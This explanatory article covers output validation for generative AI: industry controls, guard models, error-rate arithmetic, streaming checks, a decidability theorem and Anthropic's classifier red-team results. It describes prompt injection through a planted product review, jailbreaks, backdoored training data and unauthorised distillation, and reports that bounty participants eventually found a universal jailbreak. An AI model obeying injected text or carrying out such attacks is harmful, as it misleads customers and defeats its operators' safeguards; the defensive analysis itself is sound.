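# Output validation in generative AI and the threats it is meant to address: model manipulation, data poisoning, sensitive data disclosure and model theft

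## What output validation is, and the four threats

Output validation is the practice of checking what a generative AI system produces before it reaches a person or another program, and then passing the output on, changing it, blocking it or sending it to a human reviewer. Generative AI is software that creates new text, code or images on request. Most work on output validation concerns large language models (LLMs), which generate text. The idea comes from software security, where programmers have long checked data that crosses from an untrusted part of a system into a trusted one. LLMs make this harder because their output can be almost anything. A programmer can check that a payroll program returns a number, but nobody can list in advance all the acceptable and unacceptable ways a chatbot might answer a question.

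### A request from start to finish

Suppose an online kitchen-appliance shop runs a customer-service assistant, and a customer asks it whether she can return a kettle she opened last week. Before her message arrives, a developer has trained the model behind the assistant by adjusting its billions of internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) over a huge body of text until it predicts the next piece of text well. Someone, perhaps the shop, has then fine-tuned the model by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as old support conversations. The model probably runs on someone else's machines, and the shop's application calls it through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another and gets replies.

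When the question comes in, the application assembles the context, which is everything the model receives for this answer. The shop's own instructions to the model, usually called operator instructions or the system prompt, go at the top. They might tell it to be polite, to discuss only orders and returns, and to promise no refund above 100 euros. The customer's message follows. In a step called retrieval, the application also searches the shop's documents for passages related to the question and adds what it finds, here the page on returns. The model receives all of this as one long sequence, with no hard barrier between the shop's instructions and the text of a retrieved page.

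The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words turned into numbers. It computes a score for every token that could come next, and the software picks one of the likelier ones and adds it to the text. This repeats until the model produces a marker for the end of the reply. The loop doesn't check the reply against the shop's policy; training and the instructions only make a compliant reply more likely.

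In output validation, the application runs the draft through one or more output checks. Each check is a single test, which can be a format test, a search for patterns such as card numbers, or a judgment by a second model trained to assess answers. Any check will miss some bad answers and stop some good ones. If the draft passes, the customer reads it. If it fails, the application can cut a phrase, substitute a stock reply or hand the conversation to an employee.

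The recipient of a model's output can also be software. If the shop had connected its assistant to the payment system, the model could write a refund order in a set format and the payment software would carry it out. The software would do this even if the refund made no sense, as long as the format was right, whereas a customer might disregard a nonsensical answer. A system in which a model chooses actions, other software performs them and the results return to the model's context is called an agent.

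The check comes at the end of this chain, which limits what it can find. It can examine the draft and, if the shop arranges it, the context. It has no access to the training data, and it can examine what the assistant told earlier customers only if somebody connects it to the logs.

### The control and the weakness

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body that publishes security standards for cloud computing, includes output validation in its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of safeguards for organisations that build or use AI. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). The control on output is AIS-10, in the domain for application and interface security. According to the CSA's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (June 2026), it requires an organisation to check outputs for unwanted behaviour,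 adversarial patterns and failure patterns, and to filter, change or stop them where needed. The guidelines give examples for companies that build applications on somebody else's model. Delivery of malicious content is an adversarial pattern, an incorrect or incomplete answer is a failure pattern, and offensive or non-compliant content is unwanted behaviour. The preceding control, AIS-09, has the same wording with "input" in place of "output".

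Both controls use the organisation's own policies and the applicable law as their standard. This makes AIS-10 very broad, since an organisation can declare any behaviour unwanted, and leaves open how good the validation has to be. The guidelines call for documentation, adversarial testing, monitoring and a review at least once a year, but they set no minimum share of bad outputs that a check must catch.

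The wording of AIS-10 names no particular threat, but the instructions to auditors are more specific. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* direct auditors to look for protection against insecure output handling (other software trusting what the model wrote), excessive agency (an agent taking harmful actions on its own) and adversarial outputs. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), for companies that develop the models, list the same three risks under AIS-10. Neither document mentions poisoned training data or model theft there. The guidelines for model providers cover theft two controls earlier, under API security, and Bregkou places poisoning and the protection of model weights in a separate domain of 13 controls for model security. An organisation could satisfy every audit step for AIS-10 and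 would still have shown little about its defences against poisoning and theft.

In its published guidance on AI security, Google similarly maps output validation to prompt injection, rogue actions, the disclosure of sensitive data and the disclosure of sensitive facts that a model infers. It does not map output validation to data poisoning or model theft either.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of mistakes that make software vulnerable, also lists "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", as *CWE-1426*. MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that maintains the catalogue, says a product has this weakness when it uses a generative AI component that nobody can directly control but does not properly check whether the outputs fit the intended security, content or privacy policy. MITRE attributes the mistake to developers who rely on input filters and the model's own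 training and overestimate how well both work. It gives the real example of a graphical interface for ChatGPT that validated users' input but not the model's output, so the output could carry a script into the user's browser.

MITRE nonetheless discourages analysts from using CWE-1426 to classify real vulnerabilities, partly because the entry is provisional. A working group wrote it in June and July 2024, chose to publish quickly and expected to revise it. People also misapply the entry. It covers only a failure to validate, while the root cause of an incident is often an older and better-understood mistake. If a program runs model output as code, MITRE recommends the existing entry for code injection. MITRE adds that in many vulnerabilities reported as prompt injection, the only novelty seems to be that the dangerous text came from a model and not directly from the attacker. The caution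 is sensible, because "the output was not validated" is true of nearly every incident in which a model's output did harm, and it seldom helps an engineer work out what to repair.

### Four threats from the CSA's taxonomy

The threats come from an earlier CSA document, *Large Language Model (LLM) Threats Taxonomy* (Burke, Capotondi and colleagues, 2024), which sorts the dangers to LLM services into nine categories. The CSA later built these categories into the matrix. The first four are model manipulation, data poisoning, sensitive data disclosure and model theft. The taxonomy defines each briefly, and the appliance shop examples used to illustrate them are invented.

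**Model manipulation** covers attempts to evade detection or make the model produce inaccurate or misleading results. Burke and colleagues give prompt injection as the typical technique, in which an attacker places instructions in the model's input, directly or inside a document, email or web page that the model reads. In the shop's case, a fraudster posts a product review that tells the assistant to send customers with complaints to a certain telephone number. When the next customer complains, retrieval brings the review into the model's context, and the assistant gives the customer the fraudster's number. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get answers the model is meant to refuse, also belong in this category.

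**Data poisoning** is the manipulation of the data that a developer trains the model on. If an outsider slips invented support conversations into the shop's fine-tuning set, all describing a recalled heater as safe, the model may learn to repeat the claim. Burke and colleagues also include unintentional errors and biases in the original data, so old conversations quoting a returns period that the shop has since changed would count. Intent makes little difference to output validation, since the wrong answer reads the same either way. It matters a good deal to whoever investigates, because an attacker, unlike someone who made a clerical error, may have hidden the bad behaviour on purpose.

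The definition is also narrower than some common usage because it covers only training data. Planting a false page among the documents the assistant searches does not change the model's weights, so under the CSA's definitions this attack fits better as manipulation.

**Sensitive data disclosure** means unauthorised access to, or exposure or leakage of, sensitive information that the service processes or stores, such as personal details, proprietary data and confidential documents. The assistant might give one customer another customer's delivery address because the application put the wrong record into the context, or because the address was in the fine-tuning data and the model memorised it. These two routes need different defences, though Burke and colleagues do not separate them.

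**Model theft** is unauthorised access to a model or unauthorised replication of it. The simplest case is copying the weights file from a server, which output checks can't detect because no output is involved. Burke and colleagues also include attackers who work out the model's architecture or parameters from outside, and they add "distillation" in brackets after the category's name. Distillation means training one model to imitate another by using the other model's outputs. Developers routinely do this with their own models, so it is theft only when the owner hasn't agreed to it. For example, a rival shop might send the assistant two hundred thousand ordinary questions and train its own model on the replies without permission.

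The taxonomy's other five categories are model failure or malfunctioning, insecure supply chains, insecure apps and plugins, denial of service, and loss of governance or compliance. Model failure includes hallucinations, which are confident false statements that models make without any attacker involved.

### Where the threats stand in OWASP's ranking

The CSA does not rank its categories, but the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) ranks the risks to applications built on language models. OWASP is a non-profit foundation known for its lists of the worst risks in web software. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its ranking, the *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, on 3 August. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives the order. Prompt injection is first and the disclosure of sensitive information is second, followed by excessive agency, supply chain risks and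 the poisoning of data or models. Unbounded consumption (users running the model without limit) is sixth and misinformation is seventh. Hidden context exposure is eighth, weaknesses in the vectors and embeddings behind retrieval (numerical representations of text) are ninth, and improper output handling is tenth.

Three of the four CSA threats have a close counterpart there. Model manipulation corresponds to the first entry, sensitive data disclosure to the second and data poisoning to the fifth. The CSA would probably also count the eighth entry, hidden context exposure, as disclosure. SC Media describes it as the risk that users discover system prompts, developer instructions or other material meant only for the model. It reports that OWASP advises developers to assume users can discover this material and to keep passwords and other secrets out of it. Model theft no longer has its own entry.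 OWASP gave it one in the first edition but merged it into other categories in the 2025 list, according to SecureLayer7's *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions*.

Improper output handling, the entry closest to a lack of output validation, has dropped from fifth place in the 2025 edition to last. This drop is weak evidence against output validation, because the list ranks risks rather than remedies, and checking outputs is one remedy for several much higher entries, including prompt injection and disclosure.

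The ranks also rest largely on opinion, because practitioners vote on them. In 2026, OWASP tested the vote against records of actual incidents for the first time. ReversingLabs reports that the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote and the records did not always agree. Prompt injection ranked first for the third year running, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few recorded incidents involve it. Practitioners may overrate it, or victims may seldom notice or report it. The labels may also distort the count. If MITRE is right that many "prompt injection" cases are ordinary injection flaws with a model in the middle, the same incident could go under the first entry or the tenth.

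### One output or many

When designing an output check, where an attack leaves evidence matters more than which of the CSA's categories it belongs to. Some threats put something harmful into a single output, such as a fraudster's telephone number or a script that a browser would run. A check on that output may catch the harm if it has some way to recognise it. Much poisoning also leaves evidence in individual outputs, but irregularly. For example, an attacker can train in a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An output check can't find the backdoor until that trigger appears. OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* advises developers to watch for such triggers during training.

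Disclosure is different because the output may be accurate, polite and exactly what the customer asked for. A delivery address that correctly answers a resident's question would be a breach if shown to anyone else. The text alone doesn't show whether there is a breach, so the check also needs information such as who is asking, which records that person may see, or what was in the training data.

Distillation can work without any single reply containing anything wrong. The rival shop's two hundred thousand questions are about kettles and returns, and the assistant answers each one properly. Only the volume, timing and unusually even spread of topics reveal the rival, and even those may not if the questions come from many accounts. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* recommends logging who uses a model, when, and with what inputs and outputs, then correlating the records to find suspicious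 patterns. Detecting subtle data poisoning can also require examining many outputs together. If the training data has tilted the assistant slightly towards one brand of toaster, each recommendation is defensible by itself, and the tilt shows only when somebody compares several hundred of them.

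## How an output check works and how its errors are counted

Most organisations need several kinds of output check. *Model Output Filtering and Sanitisation*, a control from FINOS, the financial industry's open-source foundation, requires tests for correct format, malicious patterns, sensitive data and inappropriate content before output reaches users, applications or plugins. A few lines of ordinary code can check the format, but deciding whether content is inappropriate requires a judgment about meaning, on which reasonable people disagree. Companies can already buy much of this. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer output filtering and rated it deployable, though the rating covers availability, not how well the filters withstand attack.

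### From exact rules to scores

Format tests are the easiest checks to specify exactly. The developer writes a schema, which lists the fields an output must have and the type and range of each, and a program compares the output with it. For the appliance shop's refund orders, the schema might require an eight-digit order number, an amount between 0 and 100 euros, and nothing else. The output either passes or fails, and any two competent programmers would get the same result. But the schema can't establish whether the customer is owed a refund, so a correctly formatted order to refund 90 euros for somebody else's kettle would pass.

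With an allow-list, the developer lists every acceptable value and the check rejects the rest. This works well for parts of an output, such as the web addresses an assistant may link to. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, considered applying the same approach to whole answers by restricting a model to a pre-approved set of outputs. No unexpected output could then reach a user, but the model would lose much of its usefulness. Its answers could also still be wrong, because the check tests only whether a reply is on the list, not whether it suits the question. For example, "Yes, you can return it" may be an approved reply but false for a kettle bought two years ago.

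A pattern search looks for text that should not be there. The developer supplies words, phrases or regular expressions (compact descriptions of sets of strings, such as "sixteen digits, perhaps with spaces"), and the program returns every match and its position. Patterns can include a little context. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), a paper on the mathematical limits of output checks, gives the example of a rule that flags one word unless a particular second word comes straight after it. Patterns can't express meaning, so a search for card numbers will flag a sixteen-digit parcel number, and a search for addresses will miss an address in a layout that nobody foresaw.

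Some checks compare the answer with a reference source, such as the shop's order database or its returns page. If the answer contains a single value, like a price, the comparison can be exact. If it contains a sentence, another model usually judges whether the source supports that sentence, so the comparison is no longer exact. A reference check cannot assess claims that the reference doesn't cover, and it passes any error that the reference shares, such as outdated information on the returns page.

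Developers check the remaining policies, those about meaning, with guard models, which are separate models trained to judge prompts or answers. A guard model usually takes a written policy, the user's prompt and the answer. It returns a score between 0 and 1, either for the whole policy or for each category of harm, and the application flags the answer if the score passes a threshold. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes a small guard model with 0.8 billion parameters. The model's policy text is one paragraph on what makes an answer safe or unsafe, followed by 27 categories. *PGuard* (2026), from researchers at Alibaba, uses 29 categories with a separate threshold for each, so an application can be strict about weapons and lenient about swearing.

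A guard model can try to enforce almost any policy that can be put into words, but nobody can predict exactly which answers it will flag. It also can't detect a violation that depends on facts outside its input, such as whether a customer is allowed to see a particular delivery address.

Developers don't agree on what a guard should flag. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, found that a guard that matched one public test set well was far too strict for another, though such disagreements were milder for answers than for prompts. The team gave its own guards a third label, "controversial", which each application can treat as safe or unsafe. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of their guard. They attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the test set and 18.1% to differences in policy, counting some errors under two causes.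 About two thirds were genuine mistakes. Published error rates for guard models therefore partly measure how far the guard's policy differs from the test set's.

### What happens to a flagged answer

The application can pass an answer, modify it, block it or escalate it to a person or a slower check. Glukhov and colleagues describe the first three with a single function f, which returns the output x unchanged if it is permissible and otherwise returns some other permissible text x′. Blocking is then an extreme modification, in which x′ is a stock refusal. For violations, FINOS requires the application to redact the output, encode it (rewrite special characters so that a browser displays them instead of executing them) or reject it.

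The type of check limits what the application can do with a flagged answer. A pattern search returns the position of a match, so the application can remove a card number and still deliver a usable answer. A guard model that gives one score for a whole answer does not locate the problem, so the main options are to block the answer or escalate it. Removing text can also be risky, because a set of safety instructions with one sentence missing may be worse than no answer.

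Escalation takes time when a customer may be waiting, and it can't correct every kind of error. In *PGuard*, a slower second guard reviewed what the first had flagged and cut the share of ordinary answers blocked from 0.215% to 0.056%, but it couldn't catch violations that the first guard had missed because it never received them.

### Counting the errors

If somebody establishes the correct verdict for every output, each one falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are violations that the check flagged, and false negatives (FN) are violations that it missed. False positives (FP) are acceptable outputs that it flagged, and true negatives (TN) are acceptable outputs that it passed. Three ratios summarise them:

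detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

The detection rate concerns only violations, and the false positive rate only acceptable outputs, so neither depends on how common violations are. Precision mixes the two groups and does depend on it. If p is the share of outputs that are violations, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, then

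precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

As *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out, this falls towards zero as p does, for any fixed D and F.

Suppose a service gives one million answers a day, 100 of which are violations, and its check has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The check catches 95 violations and misses 5. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 answers, or about 1,000. Of some 1,095 alarms a day, 95 are real, so precision is just under 9%. Someone who expects most alarms to be real because both rates look good is committing the base-rate fallacy, which means neglecting how rare violations are. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites work by Bar-Hillel from 1980 on this fallacy.

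The table shows what happens to the same million answers if the check changes.

| Check | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 0.1% false positives | 95 | 5 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Perfect detection, 0.1% false positives | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 95% detection, 0.05% false positives | 95 | 5 | 500 | 16.0% |
| 78% detection, 0.05% false positives | 78 | 22 | 500 | 13.5% |
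| 95% detection, 1.43% false positives | 95 | 5 | 14,300 | 0.7% |

Halving the false positive rate nearly doubles precision and leaves reviewers 500 fewer answers to check each day. Perfect detection would catch five more violations, which may matter a great deal, but would hardly change precision. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half of all alarms to be real.

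Halving the false positive rate may also reduce detection, as in the fourth row. Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline training answers as safe, without adding unsafe answers on the same topics for contrast. The false positive rate halved, but detection dropped by 17 points, apparently because the guard had learned to treat whole topics as safe. They later trained a guard on matched pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. That version produced 38% fewer false positives than their original guard and scored higher overall.

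The last row uses a measured rate. *PGuard* reports tests of 14 guards and guard variants on answers to harmless requests. The guards flagged between 0.12% and 1.67% of answers on Alpaca, a collection of simple instructions, and between 1.43% and 10.42% on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The larger streaming version of Qwen3Guard flagged 0.12% on Alpaca and 1.94% on WildChat, a sixteenfold increase. Some of the WildChat conversations may not have been harmless, which would make the WildChat rates too high. Even so, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% looks optimistic for a guard model on open-ended conversation, and at the lowest WildChat rate more than 99% of the alarms in the example would be false.

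Benchmarks make this easy to overlook because they contain so many violations. In the six test sets that Lenin and colleagues used, between 16.7% and 57.4% of the answers were unsafe. If half of all answers were violations, the check in the example would have a precision of 99.9%. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which also depends on the share of violations in the test set. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends estimating false alarms from a system's own harmless traffic and reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates.

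A check with low precision can still be worth using. The same paper gives the example of a callback before a large money transfer, which can justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would. For the appliance shop, holding twelve refund orders for a minute to stop one bad one is probably worthwhile, but refusing to answer twelve customers to stop one rude reply is not.

### Checking an answer while the model is still writing it

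The check described so far runs on the finished answer. Many chat applications display text as the model produces it, so the user may have read the whole answer before the check finishes. The application can withhold the answer until the check is complete, which makes the user wait, or it can use a streaming check, which runs during generation. Streaming has no benefit when the recipient is payment software, which needs the complete order anyway.

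After every token, a typical streaming guard recomputes the probability that the answer so far is unsafe. The developer needs a rule for when to stop. A single threshold reacts to isolated high scores, while a rule that waits for a long run of high scores cannot stop a harmful answer of two or three tokens. The English version of Lenin and colleagues' guard therefore stops after one token scoring at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens scoring at least 0.70. Qwen3Guard requires two consecutive flagged tokens. In *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), the application stops after k harmful tokens, and the operator chooses k to balance sensitivity against tolerance. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking sentence by sentence, on the grounds that single tokens carry only fragments of meaning.

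None of these rules lets the guard see words that haven't been written yet. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, give the example of a guard that blocks an answer at the word "overdose" when the answer is about preventing one. Lenin and colleagues say streaming adds two errors to the usual ones. The guard can stop an answer that would have been fine, or it can stop a bad one only after the user has read the harmful part. An ordinary detection rate counts the late stop as a success, because the guard did flag the answer.

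The Qwen team measured the overall loss by building both kinds of guard from the same family of models. With the largest guard, average F1 on English answers fell from 83.9 for finished answers to 81.1 for streamed ones. With the middle-sized one, it fell from 83.7 to 81.8. The team attributes the gap to partial context and to the simpler classifier that streaming requires.

An average can understate the loss on sensitive topics. Wang and colleagues tested guards on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The streaming version of the smallest Qwen3Guard wrongly refused 28.4% of them, compared with 17.1% for the version that judged the prompt and the finished answer. They then added a second pass that runs when the streaming guard flags a token. It predicts how the answer will probably continue and reasons about the whole, and the application stops only if both verdicts are "unsafe". Wrongful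 refusals fell to 7.2%, and rose to 28.7% when the researchers removed this step. Because the step adds reasoning as well as a forecast, these figures don't establish how much of the improvement came from the forecast.

*PGuard* supports streaming with the finding that 86.3% of the unsafe answers its guard detected triggered it within the first tenth of the text. But Lenin and colleagues observe that in typical datasets nearly every harmful answer is harmful from its first word, so a guard can score well by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. In their own first training set, only 2.2% of unsafe answers began with anything harmless. When they tested the resulting guard on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it judged both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. Early flags on such data are therefore weak evidence that a guard would catch an answer that turns harmful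 halfway through.

*PGuard* estimates that running a second large model as a guard can raise the cost of serving answers to as much as 2.7 times the original. Its alternative uses values that the main model has already computed, and the optimised version reduced output speed by at most 2.9% in the paper's tests. This method requires access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents a model through an API doesn't have.

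### Where a perfect check is possible

Better training can lower both error rates. In November 2026, Amer and colleagues proved exactly how the policy determines whether any check could bring both to zero.

A policy is a set B of forbidden strings. A guard is any computable function that takes a prompt and an output and returns "block" or "pass". Computable means that a program can work out the result and always finishes. The guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Meeting only one of these conditions is trivial, since a guard can block everything or pass everything. A policy is decidable if some algorithm always stops and correctly returns whether a given string is in B. The theorem is that, for a model that can produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

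If B is decidable, its decision algorithm can serve as the guard. Conversely, if an exact guard exists, B is decidable. To decide whether a string w is forbidden, we run the model on every combination of prompt and random seed, one after another, until it outputs w. The search must end because the model can produce every string. We then give the guard w and the prompt that produced it. Because the guard is exact, its verdict settles whether w is forbidden. This argument holds however the guard works, even if it is itself a language model.

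For an undecidable policy, every guard also makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections to make it exact, which the theorem rules out. A guard that blocks every forbidden output must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

A ban on certain phrasings is decidable if regular expressions can describe them, because a simple program can read the text once and always return the correct verdict. A ban on exactly those programs that delete a customer's files when run is undecidable. For any program M, one can write a new program that first runs M, without touching any files, and then deletes the customer's files. The new program deletes the files if and only if M eventually stops. An algorithm that enforced the ban exactly could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no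 algorithm can do. Amer and colleagues give a ban on false statements of arithmetic as another undecidable case, although this ban becomes decidable if the statements involve only addition.

Glukhov and colleagues had made a related argument in 2023. They distinguished syntactic rules, about what a text contains, from semantic rules, about what it means or does. For semantic rules about programs, they used Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. They concluded that no check can reliably determine, for every program a model writes, whether it is permissible. Amer and colleagues credit them with the impossibility half of the new theorem for this class of policies. The new work covers policies in general and also establishes when an exact guard exists.

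The 2023 paper's second argument concerns outputs of limited length. A recipient may be able to decode a harmless-looking text into a forbidden one, and a check without information about what the recipient can decode has no basis for distinguishing such a text from a harmless one. The argument assumes that the model can carry out any encoding it is instructed to use, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that this may not be true of existing models. The argument doesn't contradict the newer theorem, because that theorem uses a fixed set of forbidden strings, regardless of what the recipient knows.

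Amer and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rule out an exact guard for real models, which stop at some maximum length. The set of forbidden outputs is then finite, so such a guard exists in principle, if only as an impractically long list. But if the policy is undecidable, no general method can construct the guard from the length limit.

The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error. For any probability distribution of outputs, some finite collection of strings accounts for nearly all of them. A guard that passes only the permitted strings in that collection lets nothing forbidden through, and a large enough collection makes its blocking of permitted outputs as rare as desired. The guard still makes infinitely many mistakes, but on strings that almost never occur. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the false positive rate in the earlier example must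 stay at 0.1%, or any other figure above zero. It also does not show how to lower that rate, and a small average error offers little protection if an attacker is choosing which outputs occur.

They advise against writing rules such as "the system must never output X" when X depends on meaning or effect. A policy should instead state the acceptable error rate, for what use and against what adversary. If a rule must hold without exception, they recommend enforcing it on actions. If a monitor sees everything a program does while it runs and can halt it before any step, it can enforce a ban on listed actions exactly, even though no guard could predict those actions from the program's text. For example, the shop's payment software can refuse every refund above 100 euros, whatever the assistant wrote.

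## Model manipulation: checking answers for forbidden content

A jailbreak succeeds only if the model's answer contains something the policy forbids, whereas injected instructions may aim to trigger an action by other software. Checking answers is therefore well suited to catching jailbreaks. A user can word a forbidden request in many ways, and a guard model that reads only the prompt has to infer the intent behind the wording. The answer has to be useful to the user, so it usually states the forbidden information fairly plainly.

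Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, report some evidence for this from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They trained one guard model to judge prompts and another to judge answers, then tested both on kinds of jailbreak that were missing from the training data. The guard for answers did unexpectedly well. The researchers suggest this was because the answers still resembled those in training, even though the prompts did not. Many of the unfamiliar jailbreaks also made the model write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious.

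Some answers make sense only next to the question, so answers aren't always easier to judge than questions. "Yes, twice that amount should do it" is harmless if the customer asked about descaling a kettle, but not if she asked about poisoning a dog.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guard models on 5,000 examples, each with a prompt, the model's written reasoning and its final answer. The guards' average F1 was 75.75% on prompts, 70.53% on final answers and 66.31% on reasoning, and 14 of the 18 did best on prompts. Much of the gap between prompts and answers may arise because 57% of the prompts were unsafe but only 45% of the answers. A guard that caught 70% of violations and wrongly flagged 20% of acceptable texts in both groups would have an F1 of 75.6% on prompts and 72.0% on answers. This doesn't explain the lower score on reasoning, 46% of which was unsafe, almost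 the same share as for answers. The reasoning score matters for applications that display the reasoning, because a model can write out harmful details there and then refuse in its final answer.

Checking answers produces fewer false alarms than checking prompts. In real harmless traffic, the variants of *PGuard* flagged between 3.69% and 5.05% of prompts on average, but 2.32% to 2.80% of answers.

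### From a written policy to a pair of classifiers

Sharma and colleagues set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that work on nearly every question in a dangerous field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic calls its guard models classifiers, and the "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a policy that permits recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. Without the list of permitted content, the classifiers refuse too many harmless questions about chemistry.

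The researchers used a language model without safety training to turn this policy into training data. The model wrote prompts for every category, with harmful and harmless answers, and a second model removed any refusals. Software then translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. After adding harmless material, the researchers fine-tuned an input classifier, which reads prompts, and an output classifier, which reads answers. When the policy changes, they can edit the constitution and generate new data without collecting examples by hand.

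The output classifier checks an answer as it is generated and predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful. Sharma and colleagues measured how often it stopped an answer too late. They took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, 96.7% of which the system blocked, and cut each answer caught by the output classifier at the point where the user would have stopped receiving text. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of attempts, the user would already have seen harmful information.

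For a harder test, Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype (red teaming). It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. The researchers traced one apparent success to a software bug that kept delivering text, up to 128 tokens, after the classifier had flagged the answer. But the prototype was far too strict to deploy, since it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai.

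Sharma and colleagues used a sample of the attackers' prompts to measure how much each classifier helped. About 14% of attacks succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training alone. The input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

A later version, with a longer list of permitted topics and classifiers that needed less computation, was practical to run, though it covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computation by 23.7% and refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic reports that the increase was not statistically significant. In a public trial in February 2025, 339 people attacked a system of this kind for about 3,700 hours in total. It withstood the attacks for five days,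 but by the end of the seventh day one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

### Judging the answer together with its prompt

The first system used separate classifiers for prompts and answers, so neither could recognise harm that appeared only when the two were read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) replaced both with a single exchange classifier, which judges the prompt first, then keeps judging the answer together with the prompt as the answer is generated. The existing input classifier worked well in this role without special training. However, it was a larger model than the old output classifier, so using it on every answer increased the computation needed for checking by 50%.

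Red teamers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions past both designs. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious vulnerability when one attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. They recorded 13 in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is about half as many per query.

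These counts are small. If the two designs were equally strong and every query had the same chance of success, the exchange classifier would still account for two or fewer of the 15 discoveries about a quarter of the time. The designs also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference. The time spent on attacks gives some further evidence that the exchange classifier is stronger. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work, while the only attack to do so against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

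### A cheap check first

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues used two classifiers in a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes those it flags to a larger, more accurate one, which determines whether to refuse. A false alarm at the first stage uses extra computation but doesn't block the user, so the first classifier's threshold for flagging can be low.

The second-stage classifier cost about three times as much to run as the first and received about 10% of traffic. If the first costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of the cascade is

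1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3 units

compared with 3 units for using the larger classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 1/1.3, or 77%, of the total, which matches the share in the paper. With these prices, a cascade saves money as long as it escalates less than two thirds of traffic. The total cost fell 5.4-fold from that of the exchange classifier, but much of this came from a newer second-stage model and more efficient software.

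The second stage checks only what the first one flags, so Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks collected in earlier internal tests. Red teamers then found 5 serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. No single attack got answers to all eight questions that were about as detailed as an unguarded model's. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme measures only what its own participants find, so it can miss gaps that other determined attackers still find in safeguards of this kind.

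### Probes on the model's own activations

Even a small classifier has to process the whole exchange again. Cunningham and colleagues avoided most of this work by using activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the main model computes anyway while handling a token. A linear probe is a small formula, fitted to labelled examples, that turns these numbers into a probability of harm:

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

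Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, joined end to end across all layers. W contains one learned weight for each activation, and W · ψ_t is the weighted sum of the activations. The learned constant b shifts this sum to give a score z. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts z into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 50%.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much computation the checks need for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate guard needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

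A single token can get a high score by accident. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the score over the latest M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

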